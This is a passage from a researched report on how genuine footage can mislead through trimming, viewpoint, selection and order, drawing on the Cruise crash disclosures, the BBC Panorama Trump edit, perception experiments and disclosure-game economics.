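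The finding on intent warrants caution. The investigators did not interview any of the regulators, so the account of the meetings rests mainly on Cruise's own documents and its employees' memories. Some of that evidence was unfavourable to the company, including second-hand reports that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" when the DMV did not notice the dragging. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the investigators' clients included GM as well as Cruise. The report is itself selective, since it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's.

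In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the second movement and the dragging (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). The charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024).

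The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise employees sought to hide the details of the accident from regulators. Cruise's later admission makes that hard to accept for the written report at issue in the criminal charge. The admission does not directly contradict the firm's narrower conclusion about intent, which Cruise's own summary presented as applying to the spoken briefings of 3 October.

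#### What a credential would have shown

Even if the car had signed its recordings under the C2PA standard, the signature would not have helped the officials who watched over a video call or the journalists, who saw their clip in screen-sharing sessions. Neither group had a file to check.

If Cruise had instead sent the journalists a signed file with its edits recorded, they could have seen that someone had trimmed and slowed the footage. That would have given them a good reason to ask for the rest, but the record would not have revealed that the missing part showed a woman under a moving car. For the nine-minute version, a detailed record could have listed the six camera views in use but would not have included the lower front views that Cruise left out.

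NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, so a valid credential could have confirmed the video's origin without adding any information about the dragging. The false statement was in a separate written report, which the video's signature would not have covered.

### The BBC's Panorama edit

On 28 October 2024, just before the US presidential election, the BBC broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*, an episode of its current affairs programme Panorama. The independent company October Films produced it. The film used footage of the speech Donald Trump gave in Washington on 6 January 2021, before supporters stormed the Capitol.

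In the film, Trump appeared to tell his supporters that he would walk to the Capitol with them, and then add "We fight like hell". According to informitv's *BBC apologises to President Trump* (2025), the words about fighting came from more than 50 minutes later in the speech. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the film made three quotations from two sections of the speech look like a single statement.

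Michigan Public's *BBC apologizes for edit of Trump speech* (2025) reported that critics objected especially to the removal of a section where Trump called for peaceful protest. The edit also spliced separate parts of the speech together in the same file, so that Trump's later words seemed to explain what he wanted supporters to do when they reached the Capitol.

#### How it came to light

The edit became a public scandal about a year after the broadcast. Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC, had criticised it in an internal memo, which *The Telegraph* was the first to report, according to The Journal. The full speech had been public since 2021, so anyone could have compared it with the edit. Publishing all the source material exposes a misleading selection only if somebody makes that comparison and other people hear about it.

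Panorama may not have been the first BBC programme to do this. LBC reported on an earlier complaint about Newsnight, which had broadcast a similar splice of the same speech in 2022. Critics said the BBC had ignored concerns about it.

Prescott's memo had a similar problem. It quoted what Trump had "actually said", but Ball, in *The error at the heart of Trump's BBC attack*, found that Prescott had removed words from the passage without marking the gap. The memo ran Trump's promise to walk to the Capitol straight into his remark about marching "peacefully and patriotically", although in the speech he talked about cheering on members of Congress in between. Ball argued that this cut changed the meaning too. The memo's error does not excuse the film, but a reader who relied on the memo to correct the film would still have had an edited version of the speech.

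#### What the BBC replied

BBC director-general Tim Davie and head of news Deborah Turness resigned on 9 November 2025. The BBC's chairman, Samir Shah, apologised the next day for an "error of judgment". In a letter to a parliamentary committee, he accepted that the edit had given the impression of a direct call for violence, and said the BBC had received more than 500 complaints since the memo became public.

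The BBC issued a formal correction on 13 November. It said that it had "unintentionally" made excerpts from different parts of the speech look like one continuous section, according to Axios' *BBC formally apologizes to President Trump for documentary edit* (2025). Trump's lawyer had threatened to sue for $1 billion. DW reported that the BBC apologised to Trump but denied that he had grounds for a defamation claim. The BBC also said that it would not broadcast the episode again, according to Press Gazette's *BBC apologises but doesn't offer compensation to Trump over Panorama edit*.

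The BBC called the error unintentional, referring to the impression that the edit created. Somebody must have chosen the excerpts and joined them, and documentary editors routinely shorten speeches in this way. The published correction does not establish whether the people who made this cut noticed that it changed the meaning.

#### What a credential would have shown

A detailed credential could have been more useful here than in the Cruise case. If the editing software had recorded the start and end times of the excerpts, a viewer who opened the record could have seen a gap of more than 50 minutes and looked up the missing part of the speech. A less detailed record, which C2PA also allows, might have shown only that the film contained edited footage of Trump.

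The BBC could also have signed the finished film. Viewers would then have known whom to hold responsible for the selection, but the signature would have been valid whether the cut was fair or misleading.

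## How do cropping, cutting, viewpoint and order change what people see?

Moving the camera can change what viewers conclude from the same event. In one mock trial, it doubled the share of guilty verdicts. Experiments on viewpoint provide the best-controlled evidence on misleading curation, although several did not find this effect. Researchers have tested photo selection and shot order less often, and there is even less evidence on cropping and trimming.

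Framing can mislead by drawing attention to one person, as when a close shot of a suspect almost leaves out his interrogator. It can also mislead by withholding a fact. Cruise's clip for journalists, for example, ended before the collision with Cruise's own car. Most of the experiments below are about attention, so they provide less evidence about withheld facts.

### Filming a confession

Police usually film an interrogation from behind the interrogator, facing the suspect. Lassiter and Irvine (1986), in *Videotaped Confessions*, tested the effect of camera angle on 24 students. Viewers judged a confession least coerced when the camera faced the suspect, more coerced when it showed both people equally, and most coerced when it faced the detective. People who read only a transcript gave answers closest to those of viewers who had watched the detective.

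Viewers are more likely to think a suspect confessed by choice when the camera mostly shows him than when it mostly shows the detective. Psychologists call this the *camera perspective bias*. The usual explanation is that people tend to see whoever stands out in the picture as the cause of what happens, so they notice the detective's pressure more when they mostly see the detective.

*Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, 2002) reports a more realistic test, a re-enactment of the trial of Bradley Page. Page was a student convicted of killing his girlfriend, largely on the basis of a confession that many experts consider coerced. Two cameras filmed the 30-minute confession simultaneously, one facing the suspect and one showing him and his interrogator in profile. The other two and a half hours of the trial were the same for everyone.

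The 205 mock jurors were 132 students and 73 other adults. Thirty-one percent of those who saw the suspect-facing version voted guilty, compared with 15 percent of those who saw both men. The effect size was *w* = 0.19, between the conventional values for small (0.1) and medium (0.3) effects. Students and other adults reacted alike. A judge's warning about the camera angle made no significant difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

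In a second study, 42 adults watched either the version showing both men or one with the camera facing the detective. The conviction rate was 35 percentage points lower in the second group. That difference is very large, but participants discussed the case in groups before voting, so their verdicts were not independent and the result is less certain than the published test implies.

Neither study shows which angle leads to the right verdict, because nobody has established whether Page was guilty. The same team therefore ran another experiment based on the case of Peter Reilly, who confessed to killing his mother before later evidence cleared him. Viewers were again less likely to think the suspect guilty when the camera faced the interrogator, so in Reilly's case that angle made their judgments more accurate. It was still unclear whether it would also help guilty suspects go free.

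Lassiter and colleagues concluded that filming is not inherently prejudicial, because recordings that showed both people equally led to much the same judgments as audiotapes and transcripts. New Zealand's police had already made showing both people equally national policy, based on the 1986 study alone.

These confessions were all re-enactments, but *Evidence of the camera perspective bias in authentic videotaped interrogations* (Lassiter, Ware and colleagues, 2009) used real police recordings. Participants judged a confession more voluntary when they watched a video focused on the suspect than when they heard its soundtrack or read its transcript. There was no such difference for a video that showed the suspect and interrogator equally. The two videos were of different confessions, so something other than the camera angle could have contributed.

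*Replicating Camera Perspective Bias in the Japanese Justice System* (Tanda, Naka and Kawahara, 2024) reports two experiments that had enough participants to detect the bias but found no evidence of it. The experiments used the Japanese style of recording, which may remove the bias, or the bias may be less general than the American studies suggest.

### Filming the police

When a Toronto police officer killed Sammy Yatim, one video made the officer's actions appear justified, and another from a different angle suggested the opposite. A court convicted the officer of attempted murder. Korva, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *What do you see?*, cite the case as a warning against relying on a single video.

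*Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments on the effect of camera viewpoint. A body-worn camera films from roughly where the officer is standing, so he is mostly out of the picture, while a dashboard camera is more likely to show him. The researchers matched the clips so that both versions began and ended at the same moment.

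In the first experiment, 250 online participants watched real footage of two police shootings and an officer breaking a car window. Those who saw the body-camera versions rated the officers' actions as less intentional than those who saw the other versions did (5.10 compared with 5.61 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). They also blamed the officers less and recommended less punishment.

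Across all eight experiments, the average effect was a correlation of *r* = 0.30, or about 0.6 standard deviations. The largest effects came from two experiments in which actors repeated rehearsed movements for each camera, so viewers did not see exactly the same event. In two others, the cameras filmed one actor bumping into another simultaneously, and the differences were about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. (The article gives 0.29 for the second of these, but its means and standard deviations imply the higher figure.)

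The effect seems to depend on how much of the officer viewers can see. When the body-camera footage showed the wearer's arms or feet, viewers' ratings no longer differed from those for the dashboard view. Asking viewers to imagine themselves in the officer's position had no effect, which is evidence against the idea that body-camera footage affects viewers' judgments by creating sympathy.

The last experiment is the closest to a curator's choice. In it, 203 Illinois residents who qualified for jury duty read a real police report about a driver who had crashed after an officer startled him. Some also watched the body-camera or dashboard video. The table shows how many would have charged the officer with each offence.

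| Charge | Report and body-camera video | Report and dashboard video | Report only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 49% | 71% | 73% |
| Battery | 53% | 69% | 76% |
| Aggravated battery | 49% | 60% | 76% |
| Official misconduct | 65% | 79% | 79% |

The differences were statistically significant for every charge except official misconduct. Someone who had both recordings could therefore have changed the outcome considerably by choosing which to show, or by withholding the video. But of the three groups, participants who read only the report rated the officer's act as least intentional, and they were the most willing to charge him on three of the four counts. The officer's visibility can't explain that pattern, and Turner and colleagues say it needs much more work.

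Other researchers have had mixed results:

- Jones, Crozier and Strange (2019), in *Look there!*, also found that body-camera footage made viewers more favourable to an officer than surveillance footage did.
- Korva and colleagues showed 330 Canadian students a staged arrest from one of three angles, or from all three. The angle had no significant overall effect on how threatening or justified the officer seemed.
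- Pyo, Marteache and Maxfield (2023), in *Experiment on camera perspective bias in videos of police-citizen encounters*, filmed a traffic stop from the positions of the officer, the driver and a bystander. Their 830 online participants judged the officer much the same from every angle.
- According to Korva and colleagues, Boivin and colleagues (2017) found no effect among students, but police candidates who saw body-camera footage of a shooting were more likely to think the officer had fired too early.

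Pyo and colleagues suggest that viewpoint may matter less when an encounter is calm. This explanation fits the routine traffic stop in their study, but not the video in Korva and colleagues' study, in which the suspect falls, hits his head and has a seizure. Body-camera footage may often favour the officer, but not reliably enough for a curator to count on it.

### Cropping and trimming

The second experiment that Lassiter, Ware and colleagues reported in 2009 comes closest of these experiments to testing cropping. They took a real interrogation video that showed the suspect and interrogator equally and edited it into two versions, one focused on each person. Viewers of the suspect-focused version judged the confession more voluntary and the suspect more likely to be guilty. Since both versions came from one recording, neither the suspect's behaviour nor the original camera position can explain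 the difference.

This result supports the idea that a crop can change whom viewers hold responsible. It does not cover a tight crop of a burning litter bin in a calm square, which hides how far the fire extends. A viewer may overestimate the disorder because she can't see the rest of the square. The size of her error would depend on what she assumes about the missing area, and the interrogation experiment did not measure such assumptions.

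None of these experiments compared a trimmed clip with the full recording. Turner and colleagues kept the start and end the same so that only the viewpoint would vary. Their results cannot show what happens when a clip begins at the punch instead of the shove.

Some researchers varied how much footage people saw by adding other cameras. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who watched both the body-camera and surveillance videos judged the officer much like those who watched only the surveillance video, so adding the surveillance view may have offset the effect of the body-camera view. In Korva and colleagues' study, people who saw all three angles did not differ significantly overall from those who saw one. In both studies, the extra footage showed the same few minutes from another position, whereas the untrimmed Cruise video showed events that the journalists' clip left out.

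The evidence that trimming matters therefore comes from incidents such as the Cruise collision. An experiment is hardly needed to show that people won't learn of an event that both the clip and the accompanying statement leave out. Experiments would be more useful for less obvious cuts, where viewers might guess what came before or the missing seconds might not change their minds.

### Choosing the photographs

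Zillmann, Gibson and Sargent (1999), in *Effects of photographs in news-magazine reports on issue perception*, tested how an editor's choice of genuine photographs affects readers' views of an issue. They paired the same balanced report with photographs that favoured one side or represented both. The one-sided ones moved readers' views towards the side the photographs favoured.

*Reading between the photographs* (Gibson and Zillmann, 2000), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, is closer to the problem of the protest march. They wrote a news report about a tick-borne disease. Some readers saw no images, some saw a picture of ticks, and others saw the ticks and three child victims. In one version, two of the children were white and one was Black. In others, all three were of the same ethnicity. The text did not mention ethnicity, but the photographs influenced which children readers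 thought were at risk.

These readers seem to have treated three pictures as evidence about a whole population. A viewer makes the same mistake by treating five violent clips as evidence about a whole march. No single photograph had to be misleading for this to happen. The experiments test selection more directly than the camera studies do, because they vary which people or events the audience sees. But the two selection studies share authors, and both used still pictures in written reports. Powell and colleagues (2015) noted that research on how news presentation affects audiences had examined text much more than images.

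### Changing the order of shots

The *Kuleshov effect* is the classic claim about editing order. In the early Soviet period, the film-maker Lev Kuleshov reportedly joined the same shot of an actor's neutral face to shots suggesting hunger, grief or pleasure. Audiences reportedly saw the matching emotion in his face. The original footage is lost, and later attempts to repeat the experiment gave conflicting results.

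Daniel Barratt and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Kuleshov Effect Really Exist?*, ran a more careful version of the Kuleshov experiment. They showed 36 participants 24 short sequences in which a neutral face appeared with a happy, sad, frightening or other scene. Participants named the person's emotion and rated how positive and how intense it was. They tended to choose the emotion that matched the scene, and their ratings also moved in the expected directions. Eye-tracking did not show the expected differences in how participants looked at the face.

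This supports "some sort of Kuleshov effect", as Barratt and colleagues put it, but the sample was small. Every participant also saw many similar sequences and had to name an emotion each time, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Bloomberg's debate video followed his question with puzzled faces from other moments, an edit that can make viewers misread an emotion. Reordering whole clips of a march may instead mislead them about cause. If a playlist shows a broken window before the police charge that preceded it, viewers may wrongly conclude that the damage provoked the charge. The Kuleshov experiments make this plausible but did not test it.

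### When everyone sees the same recording

In March 2001, Georgia police chased Victor Harris for about six minutes after he fled a traffic stop. An officer, Timothy Scott, ended the chase by ramming Harris's car, and the crash left Harris paralysed. Harris sued, and in 2007 the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Scott v. Harris*. Eight of the nine justices concluded from the police video that no reasonable jury could accept Harris's account. The Court put the recording on its website and said it was happy to let the tape "speak for itself".

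Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the police chase video from *Scott v. Harris* to about 1,350 Americans. A fairly large majority agreed with the Supreme Court on the main questions. But Black viewers, people on low incomes, liberals, Democrats, and people with egalitarian views and a strong sense of social solidarity tended to be more sympathetic to Harris, the driver. They saw less danger in his driving, blamed the police more and were less likely to think that ramming his car was justified.

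Kahan and colleagues attribute these differences to people's tendency to settle disputed facts in ways that support their group's values. The survey can't establish that cause because the researchers could not randomly assign people's values. Differences in experience with the police could also produce the pattern. The recording also showed events from the police's viewpoint, because the cameras were inside their cars.

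Sommers (2016), in *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, also reported that mock jurors' existing attitudes to the police affected how they interpreted real police footage. In Korva and colleagues' study, judgments of the officer correlated with several measures of attitudes to police and the law, but the camera angle had no significant effect overall.

A complete recording can change minds. Justice Stephen Breyer told Harris's lawyer that he had agreed with the lower court's opinion until he watched the tape. But people who had seen all 200 clips of the march could still disagree about whether the police charge was justified, so disagreement among viewers doesn't prove that someone withheld footage.

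### Which effects have the strongest support?

The table ranks the moves by the strength of the experimental evidence, not by how much harm they do.

| Rank | Move | Main experimental evidence | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the viewpoint | 31% against 15% guilty verdicts in Lassiter and colleagues' mock trial; average *r* = 0.30 in Turner and colleagues' eight experiments | Many positive results for American confession videos, a failure in Japan, and mixed results for police encounters |
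| 2 | Choosing photographs | Two experiments that varied the pictures in a news report | Similar results, but from overlapping teams |
| 3 | Changing the order of shots | 36 viewers of 24 sequences | Conflicting results in earlier attempts |
| 4 | Cropping | One real interrogation video, edited in two ways | Consistent with the viewpoint studies |
| 5 | Trimming | No direct test in these experiments | Support comes from individual cases |

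The viewpoint studies rank ahead of the photograph experiments, but for news their lead is smaller than you would expect from the number of experiments. Most of the viewpoint studies asked about intent, coercion or police conduct, which matter in court. Someone watching clips of a march is more likely to wonder how violent it was overall, and the photograph experiments are closer to that question.

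Laboratory conditions also differ from those in a news feed. Lassiter and colleagues' mock jurors followed the trial for four or five hours. Turner and colleagues removed the sound and, in most experiments, looped the clips. People scrolling through a feed may watch for a few seconds, hear the sound, read a caption and see what others think. They may also see several clips in a row that a platform's ranking software chose.

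These differences could make the effects stronger or weaker. An inattentive viewer may rely more on whatever stands out in the picture, or may notice too little for the camera angle to matter. A hostile caption could also influence viewers more than the angle does. The mock-trial percentages are therefore good evidence that framing can change judgments, but they don't estimate how many people a misleading clip would persuade online.

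## How far can a curator who never fakes anything move a careful viewer?

A curator can leave a viewer poorly informed, but he can't shift her beliefs in his favour on average if she knows how he chooses clips and reasons correctly from that. If she is wrong about how he chooses, five genuine clips can take her from 10 percent to more than 99.9 percent sure that a march was violent. The experiments on camera angles and photographs measured how people actually react to a selection, while economists have worked out how an ideally careful viewer would react and what she would need to know.

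### Five violent clips out of 200

Suppose the march was either violent or mostly peaceful. If it was violent, 60 of the 200 clips show violence, and if it was mostly peaceful, 10 do. Before seeing any footage, the viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the march was violent. She then receives five clips, all showing violence and all with valid signatures.

Bayes' theorem gives the correct way to update her belief. She multiplies the odds she started with, here 1 to 9, by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the march was violent than if it was peaceful.

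If the five clips are a random draw, she can find the ratio by counting. C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to pick five clips from *n*:

C(60, 5) / C(10, 5) = 5,461,512 / 252 ≈ 21,700

Her new odds are about 2,400 to 1 in favour of a violent march, a probability of 99.96 percent.

But suppose the curator would have shown five violent clips from either kind of march. Both kinds supply at least five, so the viewer was certain to see five either way. The likelihood ratio is 1, and her belief should stay at 10 percent.

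The two calculations use the same clips and signatures and differ only in the rule for choosing the clips. A viewer who ends up 99.96 percent sure when she should be 10 percent sure is therefore wrong about the rule, not about any clip. The curator's motive makes no difference here, since a hurried editor and a hostile one would follow the same rule.

A real viewer would rarely be certain of the rule. The next table shows what she should conclude if she initially thinks the clips are probably a random sample but allows some chance that they come from a curator who always shows five violent ones.

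| Her initial confidence that the sample is random | Probability of a violent march after five violent clips |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.96% |
| 99.99% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 26% |
| 99% | 12% |
| 50% | 10% |

Even a slight suspicion that the clips were selected removes most of their effect on a careful viewer. Five clips drawn at random from a violent march would all be violent only about once in 464 draws, whereas the selective curator produces five violent clips every time. The clips are therefore much stronger evidence of selection than of a violent march.

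The curator's one hard limit is that he can't show violent clips that don't exist. A peaceful march has only ten, so eleven different ones would prove the march was violent. At two minutes a clip, the viewer could check this in 22 minutes. In practice, she wouldn't know the figures of 60 and 10, and a dozen clips from different phones may show the same thrown bottle.

### Why silence can count against the sender

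Economists study this kind of problem with *disclosure games*, in which a sender can show or withhold evidence but not falsify it. A receiver, who knows what the sender wants, then decides what to believe. A curator of signed footage is in much the same position as the sender.

The best-known result is that, under some conditions, the sender reveals everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may be vague about the number but may not lie. If he says there are "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best to state the true number.

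This is called *unravelling*. Sellers with the fullest boxes disclose how full they are first, which lowers the buyer's estimate of the undisclosed boxes. The sellers with the fullest remaining boxes then have a reason to disclose too, and so on down to the empty box. Grossman stresses that the argument works even for a monopolist, who has no honest competitor.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data, any of which he may conceal. The salesman can always show everything, so he never chooses a report that gives the buyer a lower opinion of the product than full disclosure would. A rational buyer's opinions are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either. The salesman's reports therefore hide nothing that matters to her decision.

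For the result to apply to footage, several things have to be true:

- The sender can't falsify the evidence, and the receiver can check it at little or no cost.
- The sender can show all of it cheaply, and the receiver has time to take it in.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.
- She knows which conclusion the sender wants her to reach.
- She notices what is missing and assumes the worst about it.

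Provenance checks help with the first condition but not the third. For the third, Milgrom assumes that the buyer can verify each piece of data and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". For footage, that statement is a claim of completeness, which no signature on an individual clip can confirm.

A sender may withhold evidence even when the audience knows he has it and showing it would cost him nothing, if members of that audience want different things. Hotz and Xiao (2006) describe markets in which customers' preferences differ and better information would make them more sensitive to price. A firm in such a market may hide the quality of a good product because revealing it would start a price war.

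Harbaugh and To observe that senders often stay silent in practice, although the theory of unravelling predicts that they will disclose. Why unravelling fails is one of three main theoretical questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

The explanation that best fits footage is that the sender may have no evidence. Cameras fail, batteries run out, and often nobody was filming, so viewers can't tell whether a silent sender is hiding something or has nothing to show. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) introduced this idea to explain why company managers withhold forecasts that they could release without harming the business. Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) developed it further.

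Imagine that a customer accuses a shop's security guard of hitting him, and the viewer thinks the accusation is as likely to be true as false. The shop's camera was working with probability *q*. The shop will publish footage that clears the guard and hide footage that doesn't. If it publishes nothing, the probability that the guard hit the customer is 0.5 / (1 − 0.5*q*).

| Chance that the shop has footage (*q*) | Chance that the guard did it, given silence |
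|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 |

A viewer who is sure the camera was working will treat the shop's silence as a confession. But if the camera probably wasn't working, hiding the footage raises the viewer's belief that the shop is at fault only from 0.50 to 0.56.

A small doubt about whether senders know the facts can protect many who withhold them. In the apple example, suppose that every number up to 100 is equally likely and there is a 30 percent chance that the seller never counted. A seller who knows that his box holds fewer than about 35 apples does best to say nothing, because the boxes of silent sellers hold about 35 on average. If the chance that he never counted is only 1 percent, sellers with fewer than about nine apples still benefit from silence.

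This suggests that a viewer should treat missing footage as a bad sign when they have good reason to think it exists. After the Cruise collision, the company was already showing reporters a clip, so the *Forbes* reporter who asked about the dragging knew some footage existed. Cruise's failure to respond was therefore fairly strong evidence. Silence from a passer-by who might not have been filming would have meant almost nothing. Requiring cameras to run raises *q* and so makes later silence more informative, even if nobody publishes the recordings.

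Timing can also reveal that a sender was holding something back. Jung and Kwon note that managers sometimes respond to bad news from outside by releasing information that shows things are not as bad as investors feared. Investors can then tell that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, if a police force publishes a mildly embarrassing video only after a much worse rumour has spread, viewers learn that it had probably decided earlier to keep the video private. The decision is harder to interpret when there is more than one recording. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) study a manager who must decide whether to release one piece of news while another may still arrive.

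### When the viewer can watch only a few clips

Unravelling also fails if the viewer doesn't have time to see everything. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which he always shows her the *k* most favourable ones. She expects this, and assumes that the items she hasn't seen are no better than the worst one she has. Likewise, a viewer who sees five clips and knows that the curator wants the march to look violent should assume that the other 195 are no more violent than the mildest of the five. She would be right, but she would still know little about how violent they are.

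A careful viewer may still learn something from how extreme the chosen clips are. The five worst clips from a riot will usually be worse than the five worst from a calm march. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen compared the *n* highest values from a larger pool with a random sample of the same size and found that the selected sample is sometimes more informative.

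Suppose each clip's violence score is the general level of violence at the march plus normally distributed chance variation from clip to clip. The viewer wants to estimate the general level from one clip. If the clip is random, her estimate has a typical error of one standard deviation. If it is the most violent of ten, its score is 1.54 standard deviations too high on average, but she knows this and can subtract it. The remaining error is typically only 0.59 standard deviations, because the highest scores in different pools of ten tend to be close together. One selected clip is then about as useful to her as the average of three random ones.

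With an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, selection harms the viewer. The highest of ten scores varies more than a single random score, so the typical error rises from 1 to 1.24. For a single clip, whether a bigger pool helps her depends on the logarithm of −log *F*, where *F* is the probability that the chance variation is below a given value. If this function curves downwards, a bigger pool always helps her, and if it curves upwards, a bigger pool always harms her. It is a straight line only for the Gumbel distribution, and selection then makes no difference.

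The contrast is larger in very large pools. With normal variation, a careful viewer could infer the general level of violence exactly from the most extreme clip in an unlimited pool, but with exponential variation the viewer's error levels off at about 1.28.

Violence at a march may well be closer to the harmful case. One assault can be far worse than anything else filmed that day, in which case the most violent clip mainly shows how bad that assault was. Di Tillio and colleagues' examples include exams in which candidates choose their questions and drug trials in which a biased researcher gives the new treatment to the healthiest patients, but they don't apply their results to news footage.

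They also show that a viewer can gain by refusing to look at more than one item. Examining evidence takes her time, and a sender who may show only one item has a reason to search a larger pool for it. If searching takes him little effort and the items vary in a suitable way, such as following a normal distribution, she does better with the single best item than with everything he has. This works only because she correctly anticipates how he will search and choose.

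### Deciding in advance what the record will show

So far, the curator has chosen from existing recordings. Someone may instead decide in advance what viewers will be able to observe, for example by placing the cameras or setting a publication policy. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much this person can achieve even though viewers know exactly what he has done.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, and initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. She will convict if the evidence makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to conduct but must report the result truthfully.

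If 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation gives the prosecutor 30 convictions. He gets more from one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows about this flaw, but an incriminating result still means a 50 percent chance of guilt, which is enough for her to convict. The prosecutor therefore obtains 60 convictions, half of them wrongful, even though the judge reasons correctly.

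He can't do better than 60 percent. The judge's beliefs must average out to the 30 percent she started with, so they can reach 50 percent in at most 0.3 / 0.5 of cases. The same limit applies to any curator whose rule the viewer knows. Suppose a viewer starts with a 10 percent chance that a march was violent, and will support a ban on future marches if that rises to 50 percent. The curator can get her support at most 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 percent, of the time, by publishing a violent film after every violent march and after one in nine of the peaceful ones.

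He would have to keep to that ratio. After a peaceful march he will be tempted to publish the violent film anyway, and if he always does, a careful viewer learns nothing from it and never supports a ban. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can commit himself in advance, but a curator may have no way to do so.

A viewer who wrongly believes that the five clips she receives are always a random sample is easier to move than a careful one. The curator can send her five violent clips after every march, and she will support a ban 100 percent of the time. Most of his power over her comes from her mistake about how he chooses the clips.

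### What real viewers don't know

Kamenica (2019) describes the receivers in this theory as decision-makers who understand how the information is generated and respond to it rationally. People watching clips online usually lack at least three things that such a viewer needs. Even a perfect reasoner would struggle without them, and whether real viewers account for what they lack is a question for experiments.

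A curator's silence is informative only if the viewer knows what the curator would want to hide. Suppose the shop's camera was certainly working, but the curator is equally likely to favour the guard or the customer, and hides whatever hurts his side. Silence is then equally probable whether or not the guard hit the customer, so a viewer who began with a 50 percent belief that he did should keep it.

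An argument from Di Tillio and colleagues shows why the motive matters for selected clips too. Suppose someone takes two random clips and tosses a coin to decide whether to show a viewer the more violent or the calmer one. If he doesn't tell her which it is, this is equivalent to showing her one random clip. If he does tell her, she has extra information and can't be worse off. Choosing the more violent clip and choosing the calmer one therefore can't both harm a viewer who knows which he is doing, but someone who receives a clip from an anonymous account doesn't know.

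To correct for the curator's choice, a viewer has to know how many clips he could have chosen from. If violence varies normally across clips, the most violent of 200 overstates the general level by about 2.75 standard deviations. A viewer who knows the clip was selected but thinks the curator had only ten to choose from will subtract 1.54 standard deviations, and her estimate will still be about 1.2 too high. An earlier version of the paper, by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), distinguishes selection that the evaluator expects from selection that she is unsure about or doesn't anticipate. The favourable result for normal variation applies to selection that she expects. Viewers rarely learn how many clips the curator had, and provenance records don't give the number.

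**Time and attention.** The buyer of apples has one box to judge and one obvious question to ask about it. Someone scrolling past dozens of clips would have to work out, for each one, what else might exist and who would have wanted to hide it. She may not even notice that anything is missing. When a shop doesn't answer a public accusation, people notice because they expected a reply. But nobody was waiting for the clip of a bottle flying towards the police, so its absence raises no suspicion unless a rival curator publishes it.

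## Do viewers allow for what they are not shown, and do credentials help?

Many people don't allow for missing evidence, even when they know exactly how someone chose what they see. In one controlled experiment, participants corrected for about half of the distortion on average, and a simple reminder removed about half of the remaining error. A Content Credential contains no such reminder. It may lead viewers to trust a selection more than they should, and C2PA rates overconfidence in its signals among the most serious risks of its standard. A credential can also make viewers trust a genuine picture too little if an app reduces an accurate record to the words "AI-modified".

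### Judging a group by one unusual member

*Selection neglect* is the mistake of treating chosen evidence as if it were a representative sample. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, tested whether a warning prevents it. Participants watched a filmed interview with a prison guard, who seemed humane in one version and inhumane in the other. Some were told that the guard was typical, and others that he was highly unusual. Those who saw the humane guard had a better opinion of prison guards in general than those who saw the inhumane one, even when they had been told that the guard they saw was highly unusual.

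An honest caption may therefore not be enough to correct the impression a vivid clip leaves. Someone could post footage of a thrown bottle, add that the rest of the march was calm, and still leave viewers with a worse opinion of the marchers than the caption supports.

In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) asked participants to predict what a jury would decide in a legal dispute. Participants read the background to the dispute, followed by one side's arguments or both sides'. Those who read one side's arguments tended to favour that side, although they knew they had not heard from the other. They were also more confident but less accurate than those who read both sides.

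Five violent clips from a mostly peaceful march would give a consistent impression, whereas five random clips would probably include people singing or waiting at the kerb. If people are most confident when all the evidence agrees, viewers who see only the violent clips may feel less need to look for more, even though their sample is less representative.

### Six numbers, two of them hidden

Neither experiment shows exactly what participants should have concluded from their evidence, because nobody can calculate how far one side's arguments, or an interview with one guard, should change an opinion. Enke (2020) solved this problem in *What You See Is All There Is* by using numbers instead of stories.

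A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants had to estimate the average of the six and earned more the closer they came. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. It added numbers from the other side only if needed to reach a minimum of three.

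Participants knew this rule. Before starting, they had to correctly answer questions about it, including one about which numbers the computer would always show.

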